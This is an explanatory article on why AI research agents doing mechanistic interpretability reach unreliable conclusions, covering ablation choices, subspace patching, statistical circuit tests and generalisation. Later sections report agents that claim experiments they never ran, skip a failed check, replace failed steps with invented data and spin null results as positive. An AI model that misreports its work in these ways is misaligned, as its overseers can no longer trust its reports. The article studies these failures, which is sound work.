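| Model | Plan soundness, out of 2 | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% |

The soundness scores cover only 17 components from 10 tasks, and the gap between Gemini and Claude is three points out of a possible 34. Two people rated each plan, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. The raters often disagreed. Their weighted kappa was only 0.37 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), compared with 0.83 for their ratings of the final descriptions. Two language models also judged the plans for the whole benchmark and produced the same order as the human raters, with GPT-5.4 at 1.85 and Qwen at 0.76. GPT-5.4 was one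 of these judges, but taking the lower of the two scores limits any bias in its own favour. The evidence that GPT-5.4 plans best and Qwen worst is fairly good, but the order of the middle two is uncertain.

The three proprietary models scored close to 2 for basing their hypotheses on their observations, so they seem better at proposing an explanation than at testing it. The comparison is rough because keeping the lower of two ratings makes the plans look worse.

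### Sound plans that never run

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code executions failed. If the code is as likely to crash when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, a crash has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the agent's belief.

HYVE has no verdict for an experiment that fails because of a bug. After five attempts, the agent must answer "support" or "refute". If it refutes the hypothesis, it must also say which claim the results contradict, even if there are no results. In the next round, the agent is prompted to explain why the earlier hypothesis failed and to constrain the new one accordingly. A refutation caused by a bug therefore also shapes the next hypothesis, and it looks like an ordinary refutation in the record.

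If each of GPT-5.4's executions failed independently with a probability of 0.48, all five attempts would fail only about 2.5% of the time. Yet Khan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low rate of settled hypotheses to failed code. That explanation could still hold if failures cluster because the agent repeats the same mistake, if the agent stops early, or if the runs that succeed aren't the ones needed to settle the hypothesis. The published rates don't distinguish between these possibilities. They also vary with the set of tasks. Gemini's code ran without error 80% of the time on the full benchmark but 64% of the time in three runs on a subset of 31 tasks.

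Code that runs may still carry out the wrong experiment. For example, a program that patches the wrong position can finish normally and count as a success. Claude's 93% success rate is therefore an upper limit on how often its code carried out the planned experiment. Khan and colleagues recommend leaving incomplete and failed experiments visible so that a person can review them.

### The choice of ablation

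Even if the plan is sound and the code works, the result depends on how the agent removes the parts it wants to exclude. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied this for tests of whole circuits. They list six choices behind every ablation:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
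- what to put in their place, such as zeros, an average, noise or activations from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

For the IOI circuit, faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when the circuit runs alone:

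faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%.

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% after replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, at the token positions their explanation specifies. But their explanation also specifies which heads are connected, and ablating whole heads leaves every connection among the remaining heads in place. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, which matches the explanation more closely. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position. Other combinations of choices can push the score below 0%, meaning the circuit prefers the wrong name.

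The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both sets average 2.25, so dividing one average by the other gives a faithfulness of 100%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, and the average of those scores is 187.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt scores gives substantially higher results on the IOI circuit, and that scores on single prompts vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The IOI circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

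Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so different results from different ablations need not mean that one ablation is right and the others are wrong. They illustrate this with a small compiled network that, like the benchmark's example, computes the fraction of x's. One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. But replacing the signal with zeros destroys the positional information, and the connection turns out to be essential. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

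This freedom makes it easier for an agent to find support for a wrong hypothesis. Suppose that a true hypothesis passes any one version of a test with a probability of 0.9 and a false one with a probability of 0.2. A single pass raises even odds to 0.82, as before. But if the agent tries five versions and reports that at least one succeeded, a false hypothesis will get that far with a probability of

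1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

and the success should raise the agent's belief to only 0.60. The calculation assumes that the five versions are independent, which overstates the problem, because different ablations of the same parts tend to agree. HYVE's agents are free to choose among ablation, patching and code of their own, but Khan and colleagues don't report how often an agent switched methods after a disappointing result.

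### Activating an unused pathway

An agent may also want to patch only part of a component, since a head or an MLP layer can carry several kinds of information. To do this, it chooses a direction in the component's activations and replaces only the value along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce exactly the predicted change through a pathway that is normally inactive.

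They explain the effect with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. It turns the input x into three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also contains the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we now run the network on the input 1 and patch in the value from a run on the input 5, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values in the two runs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along v they differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. An agent would expect this output if v carried the input. But the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still has the value 1. The patch used the difference between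 the two runs in the first unit to change the second unit, which never changes in ordinary use.

This can easily happen in the MLP layers of transformers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on the output. In the IOI circuit, an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Makelov and colleagues searched this layer, and separately the residual stream, for a single direction that seems to encode which name comes first in the sentence. They then patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. In the table below, a reduction above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

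| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

An agent that saw only the second row might report that the MLP layer encodes the order of the names. The first row gives reason to doubt this, because patching the whole layer slightly helps the model give the right answer. The third row tests the claim more directly by removing the disconnected part of each direction. That part can't influence the output, so removing it should make little difference if the network uses the direction. Removing it eliminates most of the effect in the MLP layer but leaves most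 of it in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues regard the direction as a faithful representation of name order.

Searching for a direction increases the risk of a false positive. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the effect that the hypothesis predicts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a search may well find a direction that works even if the network never uses it, so success is weak evidence for the hypothesis. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, still uses the method, training it on pairs of original and counterfactual inputs, with the number of directions as an adjustable setting.

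In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that these cases are illusions. They argue that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, where a different choice of hidden coordinates would make v the normal pathway. They also consider it possible, but unlikely, that the MLP layer does carry the information in two directions whose effects usually cancel out. Whichever side is right, the large effect in the second row doesn't by itself show that the intact model relies on that direction.

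Agents that patch whole components avoid this problem. It matters more for agents that intervene on directions, especially directions they found by searching for an effect.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Researchers can make a test harder to pass by stating in advance what would count against the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed five such tests and tried them on six published circuits. Two came from compiled networks. The other four came from trained transformers and identify indirect objects (IOI), compare years ("greater-than"), continue repeated text ("induction") and complete variable names in Python documentation ("docstring").

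| Test | Question | What it could rule out | Circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Does the circuit outscore the full model on about half of the inputs? | A circuit that usually does better or worse than the model | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, is the rest's score unrelated to the full model's? | Information about the task outside the circuit | Both compiled circuits, induction |
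| Minimality | Does each edge matter more than most randomly added edges? | Edges that the circuit doesn't need | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |
| Sufficiency | Is the circuit closer to the full model than random circuits are? | A score that a random circuit could match | All four trained circuits, up to a certain size of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random one? | Damage that any removal would cause | All four trained circuits if the random ones come from outside the circuit |

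The IOI and greater-than circuits fail all three of the stricter tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. An explanation that assigns a role to every edge in these circuits would therefore probably include some edges that are unnecessary.

The first three tests start from the assumption that the circuit is good. For equivalence, the null hypothesis (the claim that stands unless the data contradict it) is that the circuit outscores the model between 40% and 60% of the time. A circuit passes if the null hypothesis stands, so a small sample makes passing easier. An agent that ran the equivalence test on ten prompts could report a pass that is very weak evidence for the circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence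 tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences in score, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half of the prompts and below it on the rest would pass.

A circuit passes the tests of sufficiency and partial necessity only if there is evidence in its favor. With the settings that Shi and colleagues used, it passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The difficulty depends on the size of the random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits pass against random circuits 90% as large as the full model, and the other two pass against random circuits 30% as large. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a very large random circuit will probably leave out an edge that the task needs.

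When Shi and colleagues tested partial necessity on the IOI and greater-than circuits, removing the entire network did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

All five tests check which edges belong to a circuit, so a circuit could pass all of them even if an agent's description of each head was wrong. But an agent that explains single components can also use a random comparison to estimate P(E | not H). Before it counts a successful patch as support, it can apply the same patch to 100 randomly chosen heads. If patching 80 of them also produces the expected result, a false hypothesis would probably have passed too, and the agent needs a different experiment. This helps only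 if the agent acts on the result, and an agent may run a random-ablation control and then ignore it.

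## Generalising from a few prompts

An experiment can distinguish a hypothesis from its alternatives and still test only one prompt. Suppose an agent patches head 9.9 in the prompt about Mary and John, sees the answer change to "John", and reports that the head copies the indirect object. Readers could interpret that report in several ways, each a broader claim than the evidence supports.

| Step | What the agent claims about head 9.9 | What could make the claim false |
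|---|---|---|
| From one prompt to a template | It copies the indirect object whichever names, places and objects fill the sentence | It works only for common names |
| From a template to a task | It does so however the sentence is built | Passive sentences use other heads |
| From a task to all inputs | It copies names in any text | It does other jobs in other texts |
| From one model to another | Other models have a head that does the same | Other models solve the task differently |

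Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the others. For example, an attention head might copy names in every sentence with the same structure as the original prompt, but not in passive ones.

### A graph of one prompt

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it omits any feature that is inactive on that prompt, even one that matters on others. The graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" may show a path through "Texas", but it contains no information about a prompt that mentions Oakland, where the model might produce "Sacramento" without first representing California. The graph alone therefore supports none of the four steps.

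Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, would like to understand a model's circuits in general rather than one example at a time. They list the difficulty of doing this as one of the method's limitations.

Computing many graphs is feasible. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically, then had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. But an agent that wants to know whether a pattern recurs has to combine its graphs, and their nodes don't line up, because each node belongs to one token position and a new phrasing puts the same word at a different position. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) gets around this by adding up each feature's scores over all positions. It keeps a fact fixed, varies the phrasing over m prompts, discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings, and pools the rest:

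pooled score = [(1/m) · Σ Φ(p)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Φ(p) is the feature's normalised score on prompt p. The choice of ρ matters a lot. Suppose feature A scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while feature B scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others. With ρ = 2, B gets 2 and A gets 1. With ρ = 1/2, which rewards features that recur, B drops to 0.25 and A stays at 1. An agent that had seen only the graph in which B is strong would have called B the more important feature.

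Graphs for different prompts do share some features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model comes to encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts per concept. The graphs differed at the periphery, but the features that best predicted a probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. These ratios don't show what share of the graphs contained each feature. If a random feature appeared in 2% of the graphs, one that was 21 times as common would still be missing from more than half of them.

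### What a perfect record shows

Suppose a pattern, such as "the head attends most to the indirect object", holds on a share p of the inputs that the agent's claim covers. If the agent draws n of these inputs independently, the pattern will hold on all of them with probability pⁿ. When p is so low that this would happen less than 5% of the time, a perfect record is good evidence against that value of p. The lowest value that survives is the 95% lower bound on the true rate:

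p = 0.05^(1/n).

If a pattern holds on every prompt tested, the 95% lower confidence bound on how often it holds is 5% for one prompt, 74% for ten and 86% for twenty. At the same confidence level, an agent needs 59 prompts without an exception to claim that the pattern holds at least 95% of the time, and 299 to claim 99%.

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent 20 prompts per task and asked for a hypothesis that explains the component's role in the majority of them. A hypothesis that explained only 11 of the 20 would meet that requirement. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the lower bound on the true share of prompts it explains would be about 35%.

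Even these figures don't apply to prompts picked by hand. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent and that any input the claim covers could have been selected. Prompts from a single template meet neither condition. If the pattern fails in passive sentences, an agent that only swaps names in an active sentence won't discover this, however many names it tries. Wang and colleagues measured the IOI behaviour on 100,000 sentences, but these came from 15 templates. If each template counts as one draw, a pattern that held in all 15 would have a lower bound of 82% for new templates. Even this bound assumes that the 15 are a random sample of the ways to write such a sentence.

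Agents often form a hypothesis by looking at some prompts, then cite the same prompts as support. The agent chose the hypothesis to fit those prompts, so the prompts can't also count as a test of it.

### Twenty examples and one translation task

Two agent-run projects show how a narrow result can turn into a broad claim. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 projects by an agent built on Scribe. The projects were evaluated by human judges and by MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that reruns a project's code.

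In one project, the agent had to replicate the published circuit that completes three-letter acronyms. It reported a correlation of 0.66 on a metric that compares logits, but didn't mention that its code used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent followed the stated instructions, used the whole dataset, and got 0.72. The gap appeared in all three evaluation runs, and the human judges missed it.

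The shortcut made the circuit look slightly worse, so the agent wasn't choosing examples to improve the result. The difference could be due to chance. If the metric correlates one pair of numbers per example, a correlation of 0.66 on 20 random examples has a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.85. A reader who thinks the figure describes the full dataset has no reason to allow for that uncertainty. The first 20 examples in a file also may not be a random sample, since datasets often list similar items together.

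The other project was about how a model processes instructions in different languages. The agent reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as though it held across the whole task, but the value came from a single translation task. If there had been four tasks and the neuron had had no effect in the other three, the average would have been about 0.03. This time the human judges noticed the error and MechEvalAgent did not.

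Bai and colleagues don't count these errors separately, so the two cases show that they happen but not how often. The acronym score probably described the dataset reasonably well, whereas the claim about the neuron had no support outside translation.

### An agent that tries to break its own account

Haklay and colleagues' agent did better. They report that it particularly emphasised checking whether its hypotheses generalised. In the published run on head 9.9, the agent varied the verb, added a third person, and replaced the people with a company and a client.

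After these results, the agent narrowed its claim. Its final account restricts the head's role to human names and says that the head fails to activate for companies and celestial bodies. The agent couldn't have found this limit from the original prompts alone. It may still have drawn the limit in the wrong place, because the sentence about the company and the client replaces names with common nouns. A sentence about Google and Microsoft would help show whether the head activates only for people's names or for other names too.

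Another of the agent's tests couldn't distinguish between two of its hypotheses: that the head attends to whoever isn't acting, and that it attends more to the first-mentioned person when that person isn't acting. To check whether name order matters, the agent planned to read the head's attention on "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to" and on a similar sentence about Kenneth and Ryan in which Ryan gives a ring. The recipient comes first in both sentences, so both hypotheses predict the same result. In the same round, the agent tried its sentence about Sarah talking to Michael, where the recipient comes second. But this sentence also changes the verb, so the agent couldn't have told whether any difference in the head's behaviour came from the name order or the verb.

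The agent's instructions told it to run experiments on new prompts, and the tool documentation repeated the advice. The run is therefore evidence that an agent can test its own generalisations when told to, but it doesn't show whether an agent would do so unprompted.

### Different sentences, different circuits?

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compared GPT-2 small's circuits for a sentence that begins "When Mary and John" and one that begins "When John and Mary". The SAE features it found largely matched the published heads, but the two sentences had subtly different circuits, a distinction earlier work had not drawn.

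In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt. Their method follows the signals that make each head attend where it does, and needs only one run of the model per prompt. The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended strongly on the order of the names; in Pythia-160M, they depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different mechanisms for identifying the right name.

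Other changes to the sentence matter in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts by their circuits and found that passive and active IOI prompts formed separate clusters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and mostly separate ones in a Llama model. Prompts with three people formed their own cluster in Qwen. The two name orders shared a cluster in both models. An agent therefore can't rely on a fixed list of variations that are safe to ignore.

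A useful prompt variation is one on which the proposed explanation predicts that the model will fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the IOI circuit on prompts that can repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. If both names occur twice, the procedure "strike out any name that occurs twice" removes both, so a model that still answers correctly must be doing something else.

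Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands plus a control sample. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but the edges found for one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction within one band also produced different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the search algorithm.

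The method can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests found separate component groups in the six models where direct ablations confirmed them. However, the study varied only token frequency and didn't look at features inside components. Its results don't contradict those of Franco and colleagues, who varied sentence structure and found differences in the signals themselves.

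An agent that finds two different circuits should run each one on the other's prompts before deciding whether its explanation generalises. In these tests, it should keep only the edges that belong to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen components inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which would make almost any circuit seem to transfer.

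### Heads recur more than features do

How well a single prompt represents its task also depends on the units an agent studies. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks and five models, keeping the top 10% of units each time. They measured how much of each example's circuit consists of units that appear in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The medians below come from two attribution methods.

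| Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were only slightly more consistent than circuits made of neurons. If this holds for attribution graphs too, generalising from one graph is much riskier for an agent than generalising from the attention heads found on one prompt.

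The high figure for heads and MLP layers is less reassuring than it seems, because many of the same components appear in circuits regardless of the task. For these components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with RelP. For neurons, the gaps were 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. An agent that finds the same MLP layer on every addition prompt may therefore have found a layer the model needs for nearly every task.

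Generalising from one task to all inputs is especially risky. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, L16H25, whose output points to words related to "cities" when the model has to name a country's capital, whether the prompt gives an instruction or a list of examples. But when the task is to name the producer of a product, the same head's output points to "companies". An agent that had studied only capitals might have called it a city head. Published labels can fail in the same way. On general text, a "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M attends most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

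### Another model

Heads with the same number can have different roles in different models. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right name, while head 10.7 in the published IOI circuit for Pythia-160M is an ordinary name mover, which raises that score. An agent that relies on its memory of one circuit while studying the other could get the sign of the head's effect wrong.

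Roles carry over better. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, earlier work found consistent IOI circuits across Pythia models of different sizes. The overlap between circuits for different tasks seems to vary more from model to model. Li and Subramani note that in GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for recalling an object's colour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also compared the ten most important heads for each task in larger models, and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Top-ten lists are a cruder measure than whole circuits, and heads that copy the answer seem to play a part in both tasks in both models. Still, an agent that had studied only GPT-2 Medium would have had no reason to expect the GPT-2 XL result.

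An automated check may not catch such a failure. MechEvalAgent passes a finding as general if it holds for at least one example in a new model and one new data instance, and it may try up to three times to find a suitable model or data. If each attempt used one example and any success counted, a pattern that holds in only 20% of cases would pass about 49% of the time. All 20 agent-run projects passed these checks, but in some cases the evaluator had checked only whether the early layers' function transferred to the new model, which Bai and colleagues' human experts considered insufficient.

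## Reports that claim more than the experiments show

An agent overclaims when it states a conclusion more strongly or more broadly than the experiments support, for example by generalising from a few prompts. It can also misdescribe the experiments themselves. A report can differ from the work it describes in at least five ways, shown here with invented examples from the IOI task.

| Gap | What the agent writes | What happened |
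|---|---|---|
| A method named but not run | "Ablation confirms that head 9.9 copies the name" | The agent only looked at attention patterns |
| A result that contradicts the conclusion | "The circuit performs the task" | Run alone, the circuit prefers the wrong name |
| A null result presented as positive | "Removing the head has a meaningful effect" | Removing a random head has the same effect |
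| An artefact taken for a discovery | "Patching this head changes every answer" | A bug replaced the whole residual stream |
| Invented data replacing a failed step | A chart of the effects of all 144 heads | The code crashed and the agent made up the values |

The agent may not intend to deceive. It may have misunderstood a method or lost track of which run produced a number. Either way, the report misleads the reader, because it looks the same as it would if the agent had run the experiment and gotten the stated result.

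### Validation in name only

The blog post *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes research agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they hadn't. The agents also claimed causal validation based on checks that weren't causal. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) gives an example from an IOI-style task. The agent's "validation" only checked, without running the network, whether each node of the circuit appeared in a list of source nodes, presumably the components that the agent was allowed to choose from.

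Any circuit made of permitted components passes this check, including 26 heads picked at random. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief in the circuit. A reader who sees only the word "validated" will assume that the agent ran the circuit and compared it with the full model.

Bai, Holtzman and Tan attribute such cases to a lack of "meta-knowledge". The agents know words like "ablation" and "patching" but not what a researcher has to do to carry them out. This explanation fits the list check well, since an agent trying to deceive would be unlikely to leave such an obvious fault in its code. The post covers only three projects, one of them by humans, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

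### Thirty projects checked against their code

The larger study by Bai and colleagues does give rates, and it covers 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability. Ten are an agent's replications of published work, including the IOI circuit, and ten are the agent's answers to open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten are code repositories from human research projects.

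For each project, the agent had to submit a plan, its code, a walkthrough of the code and a final report. For the human projects, Bai and colleagues extracted the goals, methods and claims from the accompanying papers. MechEvalAgent then compared these documents with the code, reran the code and answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Its answers matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time.

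Five of the questions ask whether the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions are consistent with one another.

| Requirement | Projects that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusions match the recorded results | 1 | 3.3% |
| The main effects are clearly larger than trivial | 2 | 6.7% |
| The code carries out every step of the final plan | 7 | 23.3% |
| The agent or author justifies key choices and conclusions | 7 | 23.3% |
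| The main results come with error bars or significance tests | 24 | 80% |

The first row follows from the average failure rate for the five questions, which was 27.3%.

Bai and colleagues report that 80% of the projects failed on coherence, which covers these questions and others about following instructions. That figure sounds worse than it is, because a project fails on coherence if it fails any one question. 80% of the projects also lacked error bars or significance tests, so the same 24 projects must account for both figures. Leaving out error bars is a fault, because readers can't tell a small effect from noise, but it is much milder than claiming a result that the experiment contradicts.

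All 20 of the agent's projects failed this question, compared with 4 of the 10 human projects. For the other questions, the paper shows the split between agent and human projects only in charts, but its examples put bounds on some of the agent's failure rates. At least one of the seven mismatches between plan and code was in a human repository, so the agent's rate is at most 6 in 20, or 30%. At least two of the seven failures of justification were the agent's, so its rate is between 10% and 35%. Over the whole checklist, the agent's pass rate was 75.0% on replications and 75.7% on open questions, compared with 78.9% for the human projects.

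The scoring rule makes all these rates somewhat too high. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and a single failure in any run counted. If it wrongly failed a sound project 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, that project would fail overall with a probability of

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

When Bai and colleagues counted a failure only if at least two runs agreed, the overall pass rate rose, but the figure for missing error bars stayed at 80%.

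More than 90% of the projects also failed at least one question about reproducibility. Most of these failures were ordinary code errors, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and the agent often fixed them in a later block of the same notebook. Such errors are weak evidence of whether the agent overstated its conclusions.

### The IOI circuit that kept −4.2%

In its replication of the IOI study, the agent selected a circuit, ran it alone and wrote that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. But on average, the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Its faithfulness score, the share of the full model's logit difference that it kept, was −4.2%, compared with 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

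If the full model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, the circuit's was about −0.15. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", while −0.15 makes it only 0.86 times as likely, so the preference has disappeared. MechEvalAgent described the circuit as worse than random, which is a little too strong because the agent gave no error bars and a score of −4.2% may not differ reliably from zero.

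The agent should have concluded that these components don't perform the task under this ablation. That doesn't prove it misidentified every head. It might have removed the MLP layers outside the circuit, which Wang and colleagues left in place, or the code for the check might have contained a bug.

Two more runs would have helped to separate these explanations, although no outcome of either would have justified "strongly supports". The agent could first have treated the whole model as the circuit. The score should then have been 100%, and any other result would have exposed a fault in the code. Next, it could have tested Wang and colleagues' published circuit with the same ablation. A score near 87% would have suggested that the agent had chosen its components poorly, and a score near zero would have suggested that the problem was how it removed everything else.

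MechEvalAgent found that the agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, including the check that failed. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied on the published account it remembered from training. It would then have been confident of the answer before it ran anything, which would explain why the failed check didn't change its conclusion. They didn't test this explanation, for example by repeating the task with a disguised circuit.

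### The circuit that mattered less than a random one

One of the open questions was how a model handles questions that it can't answer from the information in the prompt. The agent proposed a circuit and claimed that it was important. It also ran a sensible control by ablating random components, and obtained

effect of ablating the circuit / effect of ablating random components = 0.73.

A ratio well above 1 between the damage from removing the circuit and the damage from removing random components would support the claim that the circuit matters more than other components. Here the ratio was 0.73, so if removing random components lowered the model's score by 10 points, removing the circuit lowered it by 7.3. The agent might have reported the 7.3-point drop alone as evidence that the circuit matters, but removing the circuit did no more damage than removing random components.

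The agent should have written that it had found no evidence that this circuit is especially important for the behaviour. Its results did not show that the circuit is irrelevant. Backup components might have taken over when the circuit was removed, as they do for the name movers. The random set might also have included an early MLP layer that nearly all of the model's behaviour depends on, which would make almost any circuit look unimportant by comparison.

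A fairer control would use many random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuit, taken from similar depths. The agent also gave no reason for the circuit's size. Choosing the size after seeing the results would give a weak circuit more chances to look important.

In the table, only one project in 30 had a conclusion that failed to match its recorded results. MechEvalAgent's published output shows a failure on this check for the IOI project, so the project on unanswerable questions must have passed it, although Bai and colleagues say that the ratio directly contradicts the agent's claim. The 3.3% rate probably understates this kind of overclaiming, because some of it fell under poor justification instead.

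Similar contradictions occur in other sciences. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), agents had to find a measurement that distinguishes types of particle. Four of 15 justified their choice with physics that their own data contradicted. One agent correctly rejected a false claim about electrons that the experimenters had planted, but then supported its chosen measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

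### Goodfire's three forms of optimism

In the experience of Goodfire's researchers, agents are "biased toward optimism". The company's post gives examples of three forms of this bias but does not report how often they occur.

In "shortcutting", the agent cuts corners or deliberately games the task. When a bug prevents it from producing results, it may generate synthetic data instead. In Goodfire's example, an agent couldn't download a dataset and offered to draw the trend it expected the data to show. Such a figure contains no evidence, since it would look the same whatever the real data showed.

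"P-hacking" usually means trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches statistical significance. Goodfire uses the term more broadly, for any misleadingly positive account of a negative result. One agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

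How good an F1 of 0.5 is depends on how common the true cases are. If half of the cases are true, a classifier that labels every case true has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.5 is worse than using no information. If only 1% are true, the same classifier gets 0.02, and 0.5 would be a large improvement. The agent should have reported this baseline before it called the signal meaningful.

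Goodfire also gives the example of an agent that emphasises the one input in 100 with a positive result. If each input has a 5% chance of looking positive by accident, about five of the 100 should do so even when there is no effect, so one positive result is fewer than expected from chance alone.

An agent is "eureka"-ing when it mistakes a bug for a breakthrough. Goodfire mentions agents that accepted "miraculous results" of 100% accuracy at face value. A bug that produces a perfect score is harder to notice than a crash because it looks like success. A human researcher would probably suspect that the answers had leaked into the inputs, or that the code was comparing a model with itself.

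Goodfire thinks agents behave this way because research has no equivalent of the tests programmers use to check whether software works. An agent has to judge for itself when to accept a null result and when a result is too good to be true, and Goodfire thinks current models lack the experience to do so. The company expects many of these behaviours to disappear as models improve.

*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, describes how invented data gets into a report. Several agents wrote plausible simulation code, then ran into errors, slow runs or calculations that failed to converge. Instead of finding the cause, they filled the output files with simplified approximations, fixed values or curves fitted by hand. The files had the required format, which hid the problem.

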